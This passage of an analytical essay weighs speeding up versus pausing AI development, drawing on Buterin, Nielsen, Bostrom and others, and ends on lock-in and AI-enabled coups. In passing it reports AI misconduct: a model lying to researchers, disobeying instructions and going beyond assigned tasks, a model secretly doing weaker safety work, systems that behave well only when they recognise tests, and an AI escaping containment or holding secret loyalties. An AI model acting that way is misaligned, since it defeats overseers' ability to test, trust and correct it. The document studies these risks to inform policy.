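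AI safety researchers objected that there might not be time to build all the defences Buterin wanted. If strong AI were fifty years away, people could build them, but if it were three years away, they would also have to slow AI development. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received. He now supports making people legally liable for harm that AI causes and, if that isn't enough, having the means to restrict computing power for a year or two. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he writes that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he considers a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable.

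Others doubt that anyone can steer technological development. a16z crypto's 2026 debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* set Buterin against Guillaume Verdon, who speaks for "e/acc", the view that people should push progress forward as fast as possible. They disagreed about, among other things, whether acceleration can be steered. If it can't, differential development is not an option, and the only question left is how fast technology as a whole should advance.

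Building defences faster would not help against every danger. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, describes "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap methods of mass destruction that no defence could stop. His extreme example, which he finds implausible, is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He takes self-copying robots more seriously. To prevent such a recipe from being found, people would have to suppress the research that leads to it.

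### When safety keeps its own pace

In their example of how faster technology can make catastrophe certain, Trammell and Aschenbrenner split the hazard rate into two factors:

δ(t) = A(t) × x(t), where x(t) = (1 + t)^(−2)

A is the level of the technologies that people can accelerate, and a higher A always means more danger. The factor x stands for policies and protective tools that improve with time, whatever happens to A. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the cumulative risk is

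X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

The cumulative risk equals 1 ÷ (1 − k) when k is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. With k = 0.5, it is 2, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−2), or about 13.5 percent. With k = 1.5, it is infinite, and that chance is zero.

If t counts centuries, both worlds start with a hazard of about 1 percent a year and then develop like this:

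| Centuries from now | Slow world (k = 0.5): hazard per century | Slow world: chance of having survived | Fast world (k = 1.5): hazard per century | Fast world: chance of having survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 37% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 15 | 0.016 | 22% | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| 99 | 0.001 | 17% | 0.1 | 1 in 66 million |

The hazard falls in both worlds, but in the fast world it falls too slowly to save the people living there. They might still conclude that progress was making them secure, because each century would be safer than the last.

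Whether acceleration helps or harms therefore depends on whether safety keeps pace. The next table starts from the slow world and changes the speed of one or both factors. "Twice as fast" means the factor reaches in one century the level it would have reached in two.

| Change | Cumulative risk | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Technology twice as fast | 2.57 | 8% |
| No change | 2.00 | 13.5% |
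| Technology half as fast | 1.62 | 20% |
| Both twice as fast | 1.00 | 37% |
| Safety twice as fast | 0.81 | 44% |

Halving the speed of technology and doubling the speed of safety both make safety move twice as fast relative to technology. But doubling the speed of safety leaves half as much cumulative risk as halving the speed of technology, because the world gets through the same stages in half the time. In the example, speeding up safety by 17 percent would reduce cumulative risk as much as halving the speed of technology. This supports building defences, though the example makes that case look stronger by assuming that the hazard is much more sensitive to safety (an exponent of 2) than to technology (an exponent of 0.5).

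In the fast world, only a lasting change in how steeply technology grows compared with safety would prevent eventual catastrophe. Halving the speed of technology or doubling the speed of safety would not be enough. If governments responded to new dangers by buying more safety, as in the earlier policy model, x would fall faster when A rose faster, and acceleration could be safe again. For AI, longtermists disagree about whether safety research and regulation speed up when AI does, or are mostly limited by slow legislatures and slow experiments.

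### Judging a proposed technology

Whether a technology is worth speeding up depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, what else it would speed up, and whether the extra effort would change the order in which technologies arrive.

Whether a technology favors attackers or defenders often depends on how people would use it. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which sounds defensive, but many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as protection against global warming, but Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let individuals change the climate on their own. Nielsen finds that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, while others are equally confident that they are "obviously"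 offensive.

Side effects can also outweigh the intended benefit. Bostrom considered whether people should promote brain emulation, the copying of a human mind onto a computer, as a safer route to machine intelligence. He worried, among other things, that the research might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person or their values.

Pushing a protective technology does little to change the order in which technologies arrive if companies would have built the protection anyway. Nielsen points to the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three of them crashed in the first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to make safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Markets do much worse when the harm is distant or hard to measure, or falls on people who never bought the product. Extra money for safety probably achieves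 most in those cases. Some has begun to arrive. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First created a programme inspired by Buterin's ideas.

Delaying a dangerous technology may be more practical than Bostrom suggested in 2002. Nielsen compares a ban to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also notes that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines for making advanced chips, and that the United States has used this near-monopoly to restrict sales to China. He thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

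A rough calculation combines the three considerations. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive some years before the defence against it, and that each year in between carries a chance h of catastrophe. A project that brings the defence forward by d years and the danger forward by a years changes the total risk by about

h × (a − d)

If h is 1 percent, a project that advances the defence by three years and the danger by one cuts the risk by about two percentage points. Advancing the danger by three years and the defence by one raises the risk by the same amount. If the defence would have arrived first anyway, bringing it forward does not reduce the risk from this danger.

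### Clean air and pandemics

Buterin's best examples are biological. In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI systems kill nearly everyone with quietly spreading bioweapons. Buterin replies in *My response to AI 2027* that filters, ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet light and constant testing would make such an attack much less likely to succeed. He guesses that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warning of infection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

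Without such measures, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing that number by 18 brings it below one, so the outbreak dies out. But this assumes people install the equipment everywhere. If clean air reached only the places where half of all infections happen, it would divide the spread by 1.6 instead of 4, and the whole package would divide it by about 7. Measles would still spread, but a disease that each infected person passes to five others would die out. These figures are guesses. Filters also do nothing against a pathogen in food or water.

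Air filters still do well on all three considerations. They are of little use to an attacker, and they protect everyone in a building against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Making filters doesn't teach anyone how to design a virus. Building owners probably install too few of them, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

Vaccines are a harder case, even though they head most lists of defensive technologies. Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk on balance, but an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Studying how a virus defeats the immune system can also reveal how to make it worse. In his 2024 essay, he recalls that scientists accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and that later work made it lethal even to vaccinated mice. A longtermist funding biology would therefore do better to start with air filters and general-purpose sensors than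 with research on the most dangerous viruses.

### Training AI on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a case where AI safety research also made systems more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method because nobody can write down human goals precisely enough to program them. The method also turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI.

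The method helps defenders to the extent that developers use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. But a model that follows instructions well is also more useful to criminals who can get around the refusals. Nielsen and others argue that some safety work has plausibly sped up superintelligence and may have done harm overall. Buterin supports work on making AI behave well, except when it turns into work on improving AI's capabilities.

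The researchers' effect, good or bad, depends partly on what would have happened without them. AI companies wanted products that followed instructions, and would probably have found a similar method before long. In that case, a and d are both small, and the researchers barely changed the order of events. If they did bring powerful AI forward by a year or more, the method was worth it only if its lessons will still protect people when AI systems are much more capable than their human raters, and nobody knows whether they will.

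Methods for detecting deception by an AI or verifying what a data centre is running are probably better candidates to develop first. Few customers would pay more for a chatbot because of them, so they should do less to speed up AI, and companies are less likely to develop enough of them without outside money.

### Whether danger and usefulness come apart

The approach fails for AI if its benefits and dangers have the same source. In the discussion of Barnett's case for acceleration, a commenter suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing language models. Barnett replied that AI agents able to do many kinds of human work would improve health far more than AlphaFold. He argued that medicine depends on whole industries, and that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed large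 plants for liquefying helium. People fear general-purpose agents for the same abilities that make them so useful, so removing the danger would make them less useful.

The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar point in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".

Barnett is largely right about general ability, since an AI that could run a laboratory for a hospital could also run one for a terrorist. But differential development only requires that some choices remove much more danger than usefulness. A chatbot that can't explain how to make a virus more contagious is still useful to nearly everyone. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported in July that Anthropic and the company AE Studio had built an "off switch" for dual-use knowledge such as virology, which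 can be used for both medicine and attacks. If such switches work, developers could give vaccine researchers a version of an AI with this knowledge and everyone else a version without it.

A switch would help much less against an AI that pursues its own goals, because customers pay for the same planning and persistence that make such a system dangerous. Barnett's objection therefore applies more strongly to the hope of developing useful agents without developing ones that could take over than to the hope of preventing misuse in one field.

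Even where the objection succeeds, it doesn't support acceleration. If nobody can separate the benefits of AI from its dangers, speeding it up brings both forward, so the case for acceleration has to rest on how much is lost by delay and how the pace of development affects total risk.

### Poor forecasts and convenient conclusions

People have a weak record of predicting which technologies favour defence. Bostrom's 2002 argument for early superintelligence assumed that superintelligence would help defenders against self-copying robots. Nielsen objects that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

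Buterin's forecast for computer security carries a similar risk. He expects defenders to win eventually, because developers with good enough AI could find every important flaw before releasing their software. He accepts that in the short term an attacker who alone had such an AI would find many flaws to exploit, and that his optimism is unusual among security experts. Part of his evidence is a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI compile, which is thin support for such a large claim. Even if he is right about the eventual outcome, the years before it could be very dangerous, since attackers can exploit each flaw until someone fixes it.

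Forecasts can be useful without being excellent. If mistakes do as much harm as successes do good, someone who picks correctly 60 percent of the time gets a fifth of the benefit of perfect foresight. But if mistakes do twice as much harm, perhaps because nobody can take back a dangerous discovery, that person has to be right more than two thirds of the time to do more good than harm. This favours technologies such as air filters, where a mistake mostly wastes money. Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by independent people, and studies of which past technologies had surprising effects.

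Buterin's plan also depends on who controls the defences. He argues that if the world's strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters and sensors. But if the leading systems all worked together against humanity, they could delay the defences or build them badly. Buterin accepts that his defences fail if one AI controls everyone's security, can hack all of it, or can persuade people not to protect themselves. He therefore wants several groups to stay close to the frontier, so that none gets far ahead. Spreading the technology widely would also give it to more dangerous people, which is what worries Nielsen. Longtermists who fear a single dominant AI or government will tend to side with Buterin, but fear of small groups with cheap weapons is a reason to prefer tighter control.

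People can also interpret the principle to suit their own aims. Buterin complains that some people who call themselves d/acc say their focus is "OFFENSE". Bostrom wrote in 2002 that technologies that help attack and defence equally are an advantage when "responsible" countries develop them, and most governments would call themselves responsible. Opponents of a technology can use the principle to argue against it, since almost any discovery could conceivably be used for harm.

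AI companies rely on a version of the principle when they argue that they need to build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. Nielsen agrees with them about the narrow problem of aligning their own systems, but he thinks the work is still likely to be destabilising, because it also leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned. A company that makes this argument should be able to name the safety question it wants to answer, explain why it can't answer it by studying its existing models, and say in advance what result would make it stop.

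## What slowing AI down would buy in practice

AI companies say they learn how to make systems safe by building them. If they are right, a year of delay removes more risk at some stages of development than at others, so the timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. The timing formulas used so far cannot capture this because they assume that safety work cuts the risk by the same fraction every year.

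### Pausing after the system exists

In another model in Bostrom's 2026 paper, the pace of safety work changes. Until developers have a system they could deploy, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

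In several of his scenarios, safety work reduces the remaining risk by 5 percent a year until the system exists. The rate then jumps to 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, drops to 25 percent for one year and to 5 percent for the next five, and stays at 2 percent after that. Safety work therefore removes about 48 percent of the risk in the first 1.3 years after the system is finished. At 5 percent a year, researchers would need almost 13 years to remove as much before it exists.

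These are the pauses that Bostrom finds best for existing people, counted from the day the system exists:

| Years until the system exists | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
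| 20 | launch at once | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few dates keep appearing because safety progress slows down at each of them. After that, another year of waiting removes less risk, while people go on dying at the same rate. Launching is still dangerous when the pause ends, since a risk that starts at 50 percent falls only to 26 percent if the system already exists.

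Bostrom then also lets people choose how soon the system arrives. If it is five years away and the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, existing people do best by getting the system immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80 percent, hurrying no longer helps them.

The first half of that advice doesn't apply on the impersonal view. With a starting risk of 50 percent, skipping the five years means launching at a risk of 26 percent instead of 20. That adds 6 percentage points of risk to avoid about half a point of background risk, at 0.1 percent a year for five years.

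The second half still holds, but the pause is longer. The next table applies the same rates of safety progress to humanity's chance of survival, assuming the system exists today and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

| Pause | Chance of survival if the launch risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 1.3 years | 89% | 74% |
| 6.3 years | 91% | 79% |
| 33 years | 92% | 85% |
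| 78 years | 91% | 88% |

When the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 33 years, but the first 1.3 years provide about three quarters of the benefit, and stopping there gives up about 3 percentage points. When the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 78 years, and stopping after 1.3 years gives up 14 percentage points. If background risk is 1 percent a year, the best pause in the 20 percent case is only 1.3 years.

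A pause could also raise the background risk, because the world would have to live with systems only slightly weaker than the one on hold. Bostrom mentions bioweapons, swarms of drones and wars over who controls AI. If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the best pause for existing people would shorten from 1.3 years to 6.6 months at a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years at 80 percent.

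### What safety tests add

So far the decision-makers have known how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, Bostrom has them start out unsure which of seven starting risks, from 1 to 99 percent, is correct. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the decision-makers revise their estimate. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than setting a fixed date. If the system exists today, the average wait is 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years when it is 99 percent.

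Compared with the best fixed date, tests lengthen the average pause in this scenario from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario where later safety work goes faster, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly. Existing people are better off with tests in every scenario, but never by more than 4 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

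Tests could be even less informative if an AI can recognise them. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one fails each test half the time. After four passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 50 percent to 6 percent. Now suppose that half of all dangerous systems recognise tests and always behave well in them. Four passes then leave the chance at 35 percent, and further passes cannot bring it below a third. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more prevalent than the company believes.

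### The case for stopping sooner

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, their treaty would have no end date, though they seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

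They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but that estimate alone doesn't explain why they disagree with Bostrom about timing. Even at a starting risk of 99 percent, his model gives a pause of 6.3 years if the system already exists, followed by a launch with a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. To justify stopping much earlier, someone has to doubt the burst of safety progress. That progress depends on researchers containing the finished system, and on its behaviour in the laboratory predicting its behaviour outside. A system able to defeat humanity might escape while being studied, or hide what it would do once free.

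Even a small chance of an escape can matter. Doing the same safety work before the system exists would take about 11 years longer, and at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, that adds around 1.1 percentage points of risk. So if studying the finished system for 1.3 years carried much more than a 1 percent chance of a fatal escape, humanity would do better to work slowly beforehand. This assumes that early research could keep removing 5 percent of the risk every year, and someone who thinks it would soon stall has less reason to stop early. Existing people would lose far more from those 11 years of delay.

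Until a few years ago, most people who worried about extinction from AI didn't seriously consider slowing it down. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, challenged this in 2022. She wrote that safety researchers had spent about fifteen years working extremely hard on building a safe superintelligence despite the enormous difficulty, yet treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason not to try. She also denied that valuable technologies are inevitable. In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that economic forces can be weaker than people assume, but weaker evidence that anyone can restrain an industry already investing heavily in the technology.

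Four years later, the heads of that industry were asking for restraint themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that development needed to slow down. These executives profit from speed, so they have little obvious motive to exaggerate the case for slowing down, although a rule that bound everyone could also protect the companies already in front.

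### Learning from use

Barnett expects a pause to add little safety, because he thinks technologies become safe mainly through use. Aircraft, cars, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia all improved as people used them in large numbers, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. He thinks the same is happening with AI, since chatbots have become better at doing what users want and at following their guidelines.

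The comparison works as long as somebody survives each failure. When a patient dies from too much anaesthetic, the doctors survive and can use less on the next patient. If each failure that engineers learn from has a 1 percent chance of being irreversible for humanity, the chance of surviving ten such failures is 90 percent, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 37 percent. If only one failure in 10,000 is irreversible, the chance of surviving a hundred is 99 percent.

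For the chatbots Barnett describes, the share of failures that are irreversible is presumably tiny, and his argument is a good reason to let people use them. That share rises as systems gain the ability to resist correction or do global damage. His argument then supports releasing AI in small steps, with time to learn from each before the next, which may well be slower than companies would choose. It is hard to use it to defend releasing a system that could take over the world.

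Failures also have to be noticed before anyone can learn from them. Unlike a plane crash, a faulty safeguard may go unseen because it causes no accident until an attacker finds it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses. Use by millions of people did not by itself reveal the gap.

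### How a slowdown can go wrong

The most common objection to slowing down is that somebody less careful will take the lead. Grace examined it with a simple game. Two rivals each decide whether to spend 1 unit building advanced AI. If only one builds, the builder takes the other's 10 units. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then added a chance that, if either side builds, AI destroys everything and both lose their 10 units.

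If that chance is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p on average and neither side building is worth 0, so building alone is better only when p is below 45 percent. If the rival is going to build anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better when p is below 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, a range that includes the 50 percent Grace used, each side does best by copying the other.

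On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, the first threshold falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent, while the second stays at 90 percent. Longtermists therefore have much more to gain from an agreement than the players in the original game, but within the game they have no better reason to stop alone. The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If racing makes both sides careless, holding back alone is better than calculated here.

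Someone considering a pause can make a similar estimate for a particular developer. Suppose a careful company's system carries a 10 percent risk, a pause would cut it to 8 percent, and a less careful rival would launch at 20 percent. The pause raises the overall risk if the chance that it lets the rival launch first is more than one in six. Rohin Shah worried that restrictions would fall mainly on companies that take the danger seriously, while companies that claim to be making mere tools would escape the rules. Warning signs of this would be researchers and chip orders moving to firms or countries outside the rules, and the most capable new models coming from there.

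A government might also exempt military work. Bostrom thinks this could lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a higher risk of coups and perhaps less competent safety research. Outsiders would find the military work hard to detect, though they might notice civilian releases dwindling while the state bought more chips and electricity.

An overhang builds up if people stop training large models but keep improving chips and algorithms. Suppose these improvements double the effective computing power available for training every six months. After a two-year pause, developers could train a model with 16 times as much computing power as before. If they used it all at once, they would skip the intermediate systems whose smaller failures might have warned them. Stockpiled chips, or small models rapidly catching up with large ones, would be signs of a growing overhang. The overhang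 probably wouldn't carry AI past the level it would have reached without a pause, so safety researchers would still have gained two years. Developers could avoid most of the jump by agreeing beforehand to increase the size of their models in steps. The problem is more serious with a very long pause, because dangerous systems might eventually run on ordinary computers and become impossible to control.

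Bostrom also fears that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse another. At the rates of progress he assumes, a year's pause removes 5 percent of the risk if it comes before the system exists and 43 percent if it comes immediately afterwards. If the public will accept only one pause, using it early wastes most of its value. The sign of a premature pause would be that researchers could not name anything they had learned from it. But waiting for the ideal moment is also risky, because developers may not recognise it. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of small advances and releases.

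His list of possible failures is longer. Regulation might produce paperwork instead of safety, a recession might make people more hostile to one another, or AI companies might respond by sidelining safety researchers. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could bring more money for safety. These possible failures are a reason to design a pause carefully, but whether they are a reason to avoid one depends on how likely they are and how much risk a well-run pause would remove.

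### Who would do the pausing

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. A company that is ahead can use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months long. At the rates of progress he assumes, three months with the finished system would cut a 50 percent risk to 37 percent, and 1.3 years would cut it to 26 percent. That further reduction would require competitors to stop as well.

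A national moratorium can last longer because it binds every company in the country, but it is more prone to military exemptions and bureaucracy, and it may never end. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to become permanent if officials impose it for practical reasons than if it results from a mass movement against AI. A government could instead permit only systems that meet a safety standard. That is better in theory, but he doubts anyone can define the standard precisely enough.

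An international agreement is the only one of the three approaches that stops work from moving abroad. It needs strict verification, because otherwise development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states, but strict enforcement could become oppressive. Bostrom suggests a more modest version for a close race between the United States and China. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

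Amodei's September essay sets out a three-step plan that starts with companies and widens from there. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, observes that only the first step is a commitment, under which Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside the company. The other two steps are requests to everyone else. In November, Amodei (2026) followed with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems.

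Evaluators with this kind of access can find out more than they can publish. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible for someone who wants a slowdown, but the removal leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusions. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would need to agree on what they were looking at, so a limit on something they can count, such as chips in use, would be easier to enforce than a limit on how fast AI is improving research.

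### Evidence from 2026

The case for pausing only briefly depends on safety work making quick progress. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

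Their verdict on the level of risk supports letting development continue for now, but their explanation supports slowing it down soon, since a risk that is low only because abilities are limited will rise as those abilities grow. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". On the separate danger of AI automating AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These ratings follow a series of increasingly capable models, so they don't measure how quickly safety work would improve a single finished system, but they suggest that safety work isn't clearly outpacing the growth in capability.

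In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) says the model fell short of safety standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

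This episode supports part of Bostrom's case. Researchers learned something important by testing a finished model, and the company changed its plans in response, as Bostrom says companies must if tests are to be worth anything. The episode also counts against Barnett's claim that only "bare logical possibility" supports the fear of deceptive AI, though a model that lies in tests is still some way from one that behaves perfectly for years while planning a takeover. It shows, too, that laboratory work can catch a serious problem before the public uses the system. But the pause was short, and competition might not leave a company enough time to solve a larger safety problem.

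The burst of progress in Bostrom's model comes partly from using AI to do safety research. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done weaker work on some safety research tasks, which weakens the case for short pauses.

Forecast timelines also became shorter. In the AI Futures Project's November update, every contributor expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. If either forecast is roughly right, the relevant rows of Bostrom's first table are the top ones, which contain the longest pauses. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause for existing people is 6.3 years if the system is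 already here and 1.3 years if it is ten years away. The pause is longer when the system arrives sooner because early safety work has had less time to reduce the danger.

Short forecasts also narrow the disagreement about when to stop. Stopping now and pausing when the critical systems arrive are very different policies if those systems are twenty years away, but if they are one year away, the policies differ by only that year, in which early research would remove about 5 percent of the risk. An international agreement could easily take longer than a year to negotiate, so even people who want to pause only once the systems exist would have to start preparing now.

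## How lock-in argues for both speed and delay

Lock-in is an outcome that later generations cannot undo. An AI race could lead to it if the winner stays in power indefinitely, and a treaty to pause AI could lead to it if the treaty remains in force after the danger that prompted it has passed. Some longtermists conclude that people should delay AI until they are able to choose well. Others think a long delay is one of the more likely causes of lock-in.

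### How AI could make values permanent

Most rulers who wanted their values to outlast them have failed. They died, their successors disagreed with them, and judges and officials reinterpreted the rules they left behind. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work people do, would remove these obstacles. MacAskill restates their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), using a constitution as the example.

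Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI's goals are part of a computer file, so the government can keep identical copies in many places, and the copies won't age or change their goals. The government gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution, perhaps by designing every police and military robot to obey it. Those robots and their supervisors have to keep learning, which might change their goals. The government can guard against this by periodically reloading the original AGI to check them, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

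The regime also has to withstand shocks. Surveillance and loyal robots would let it put down rebellions, and advanced technology would help it foresee natural disasters and avoid blunders. Inventions would upset the balance of power less often as science approached its limits, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

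Lock-in could also happen without a constitution. A ruler who stopped ageing, or who copied his own mind, could remain in charge indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that could design its citizens, whether artificial or biological, could make them loyal from the start, so it might not need to watch them.

A regime can also secure its power gradually. A government that will very probably hold power for 10 years can use them to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts 10 years, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving a century. If the first period lasts 10 years and each one after it is twice as long as the last, ten periods cover more than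 10,000 years, and the government still has a 35 percent chance of surviving them. If its chance of losing power also halves from each period to the next, it has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

These arguments are about what is possible, and they depend on developers being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. If they can't, the lasting goals may be the AI's own, and perfect copying would preserve the mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The later work by Finnveden and colleagues fills much of the technical gap, but we can still only guess whether the politics would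 allow anyone to build such a regime and keep everyone else from stopping it.

MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. On this estimate, how the future goes will still be mostly undetermined in 2100, but this century's decisions about power and values matter at least as much as the catastrophes longtermists usually discuss.

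### What a rush could make permanent

A small lead in AI is worth more when AI improves faster. A developer six months ahead has 1.4 times the capability of its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Forethought's essay therefore predicts that a very fast transition would leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, and that it would then probably try to stay that way. A slower transition would give rivals, courts and voters more time to react.

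A race also affects how carefully people make these decisions. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that competing developers may spend less on safety, refuse to wait for tests, and reject control methods that slow their systems. One remedy they consider is to favour paths that give a single actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if competition became too dangerous. This could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also create the dominant power that people who fear lock-in want to avoid.

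The power might go to a few people instead of a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could replace those soldiers and officials. The paper warns about AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of government or company, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the strongest AI. MacAskill expects people who seize such power to be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, so the resulting dictator would probably be worse than a person chosen at random. Delay lowers this risk only if people use the time to reduce it, for example by auditing military AI for hidden loyalties. A pause that moved the strongest systems into a secret government project would make a coup easier.

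A rush would also settle who owns other star systems. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first may keep them forever. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that happened to be strongest in those early years would own nearly everything from then on, while an auction would favour whoever was richest.

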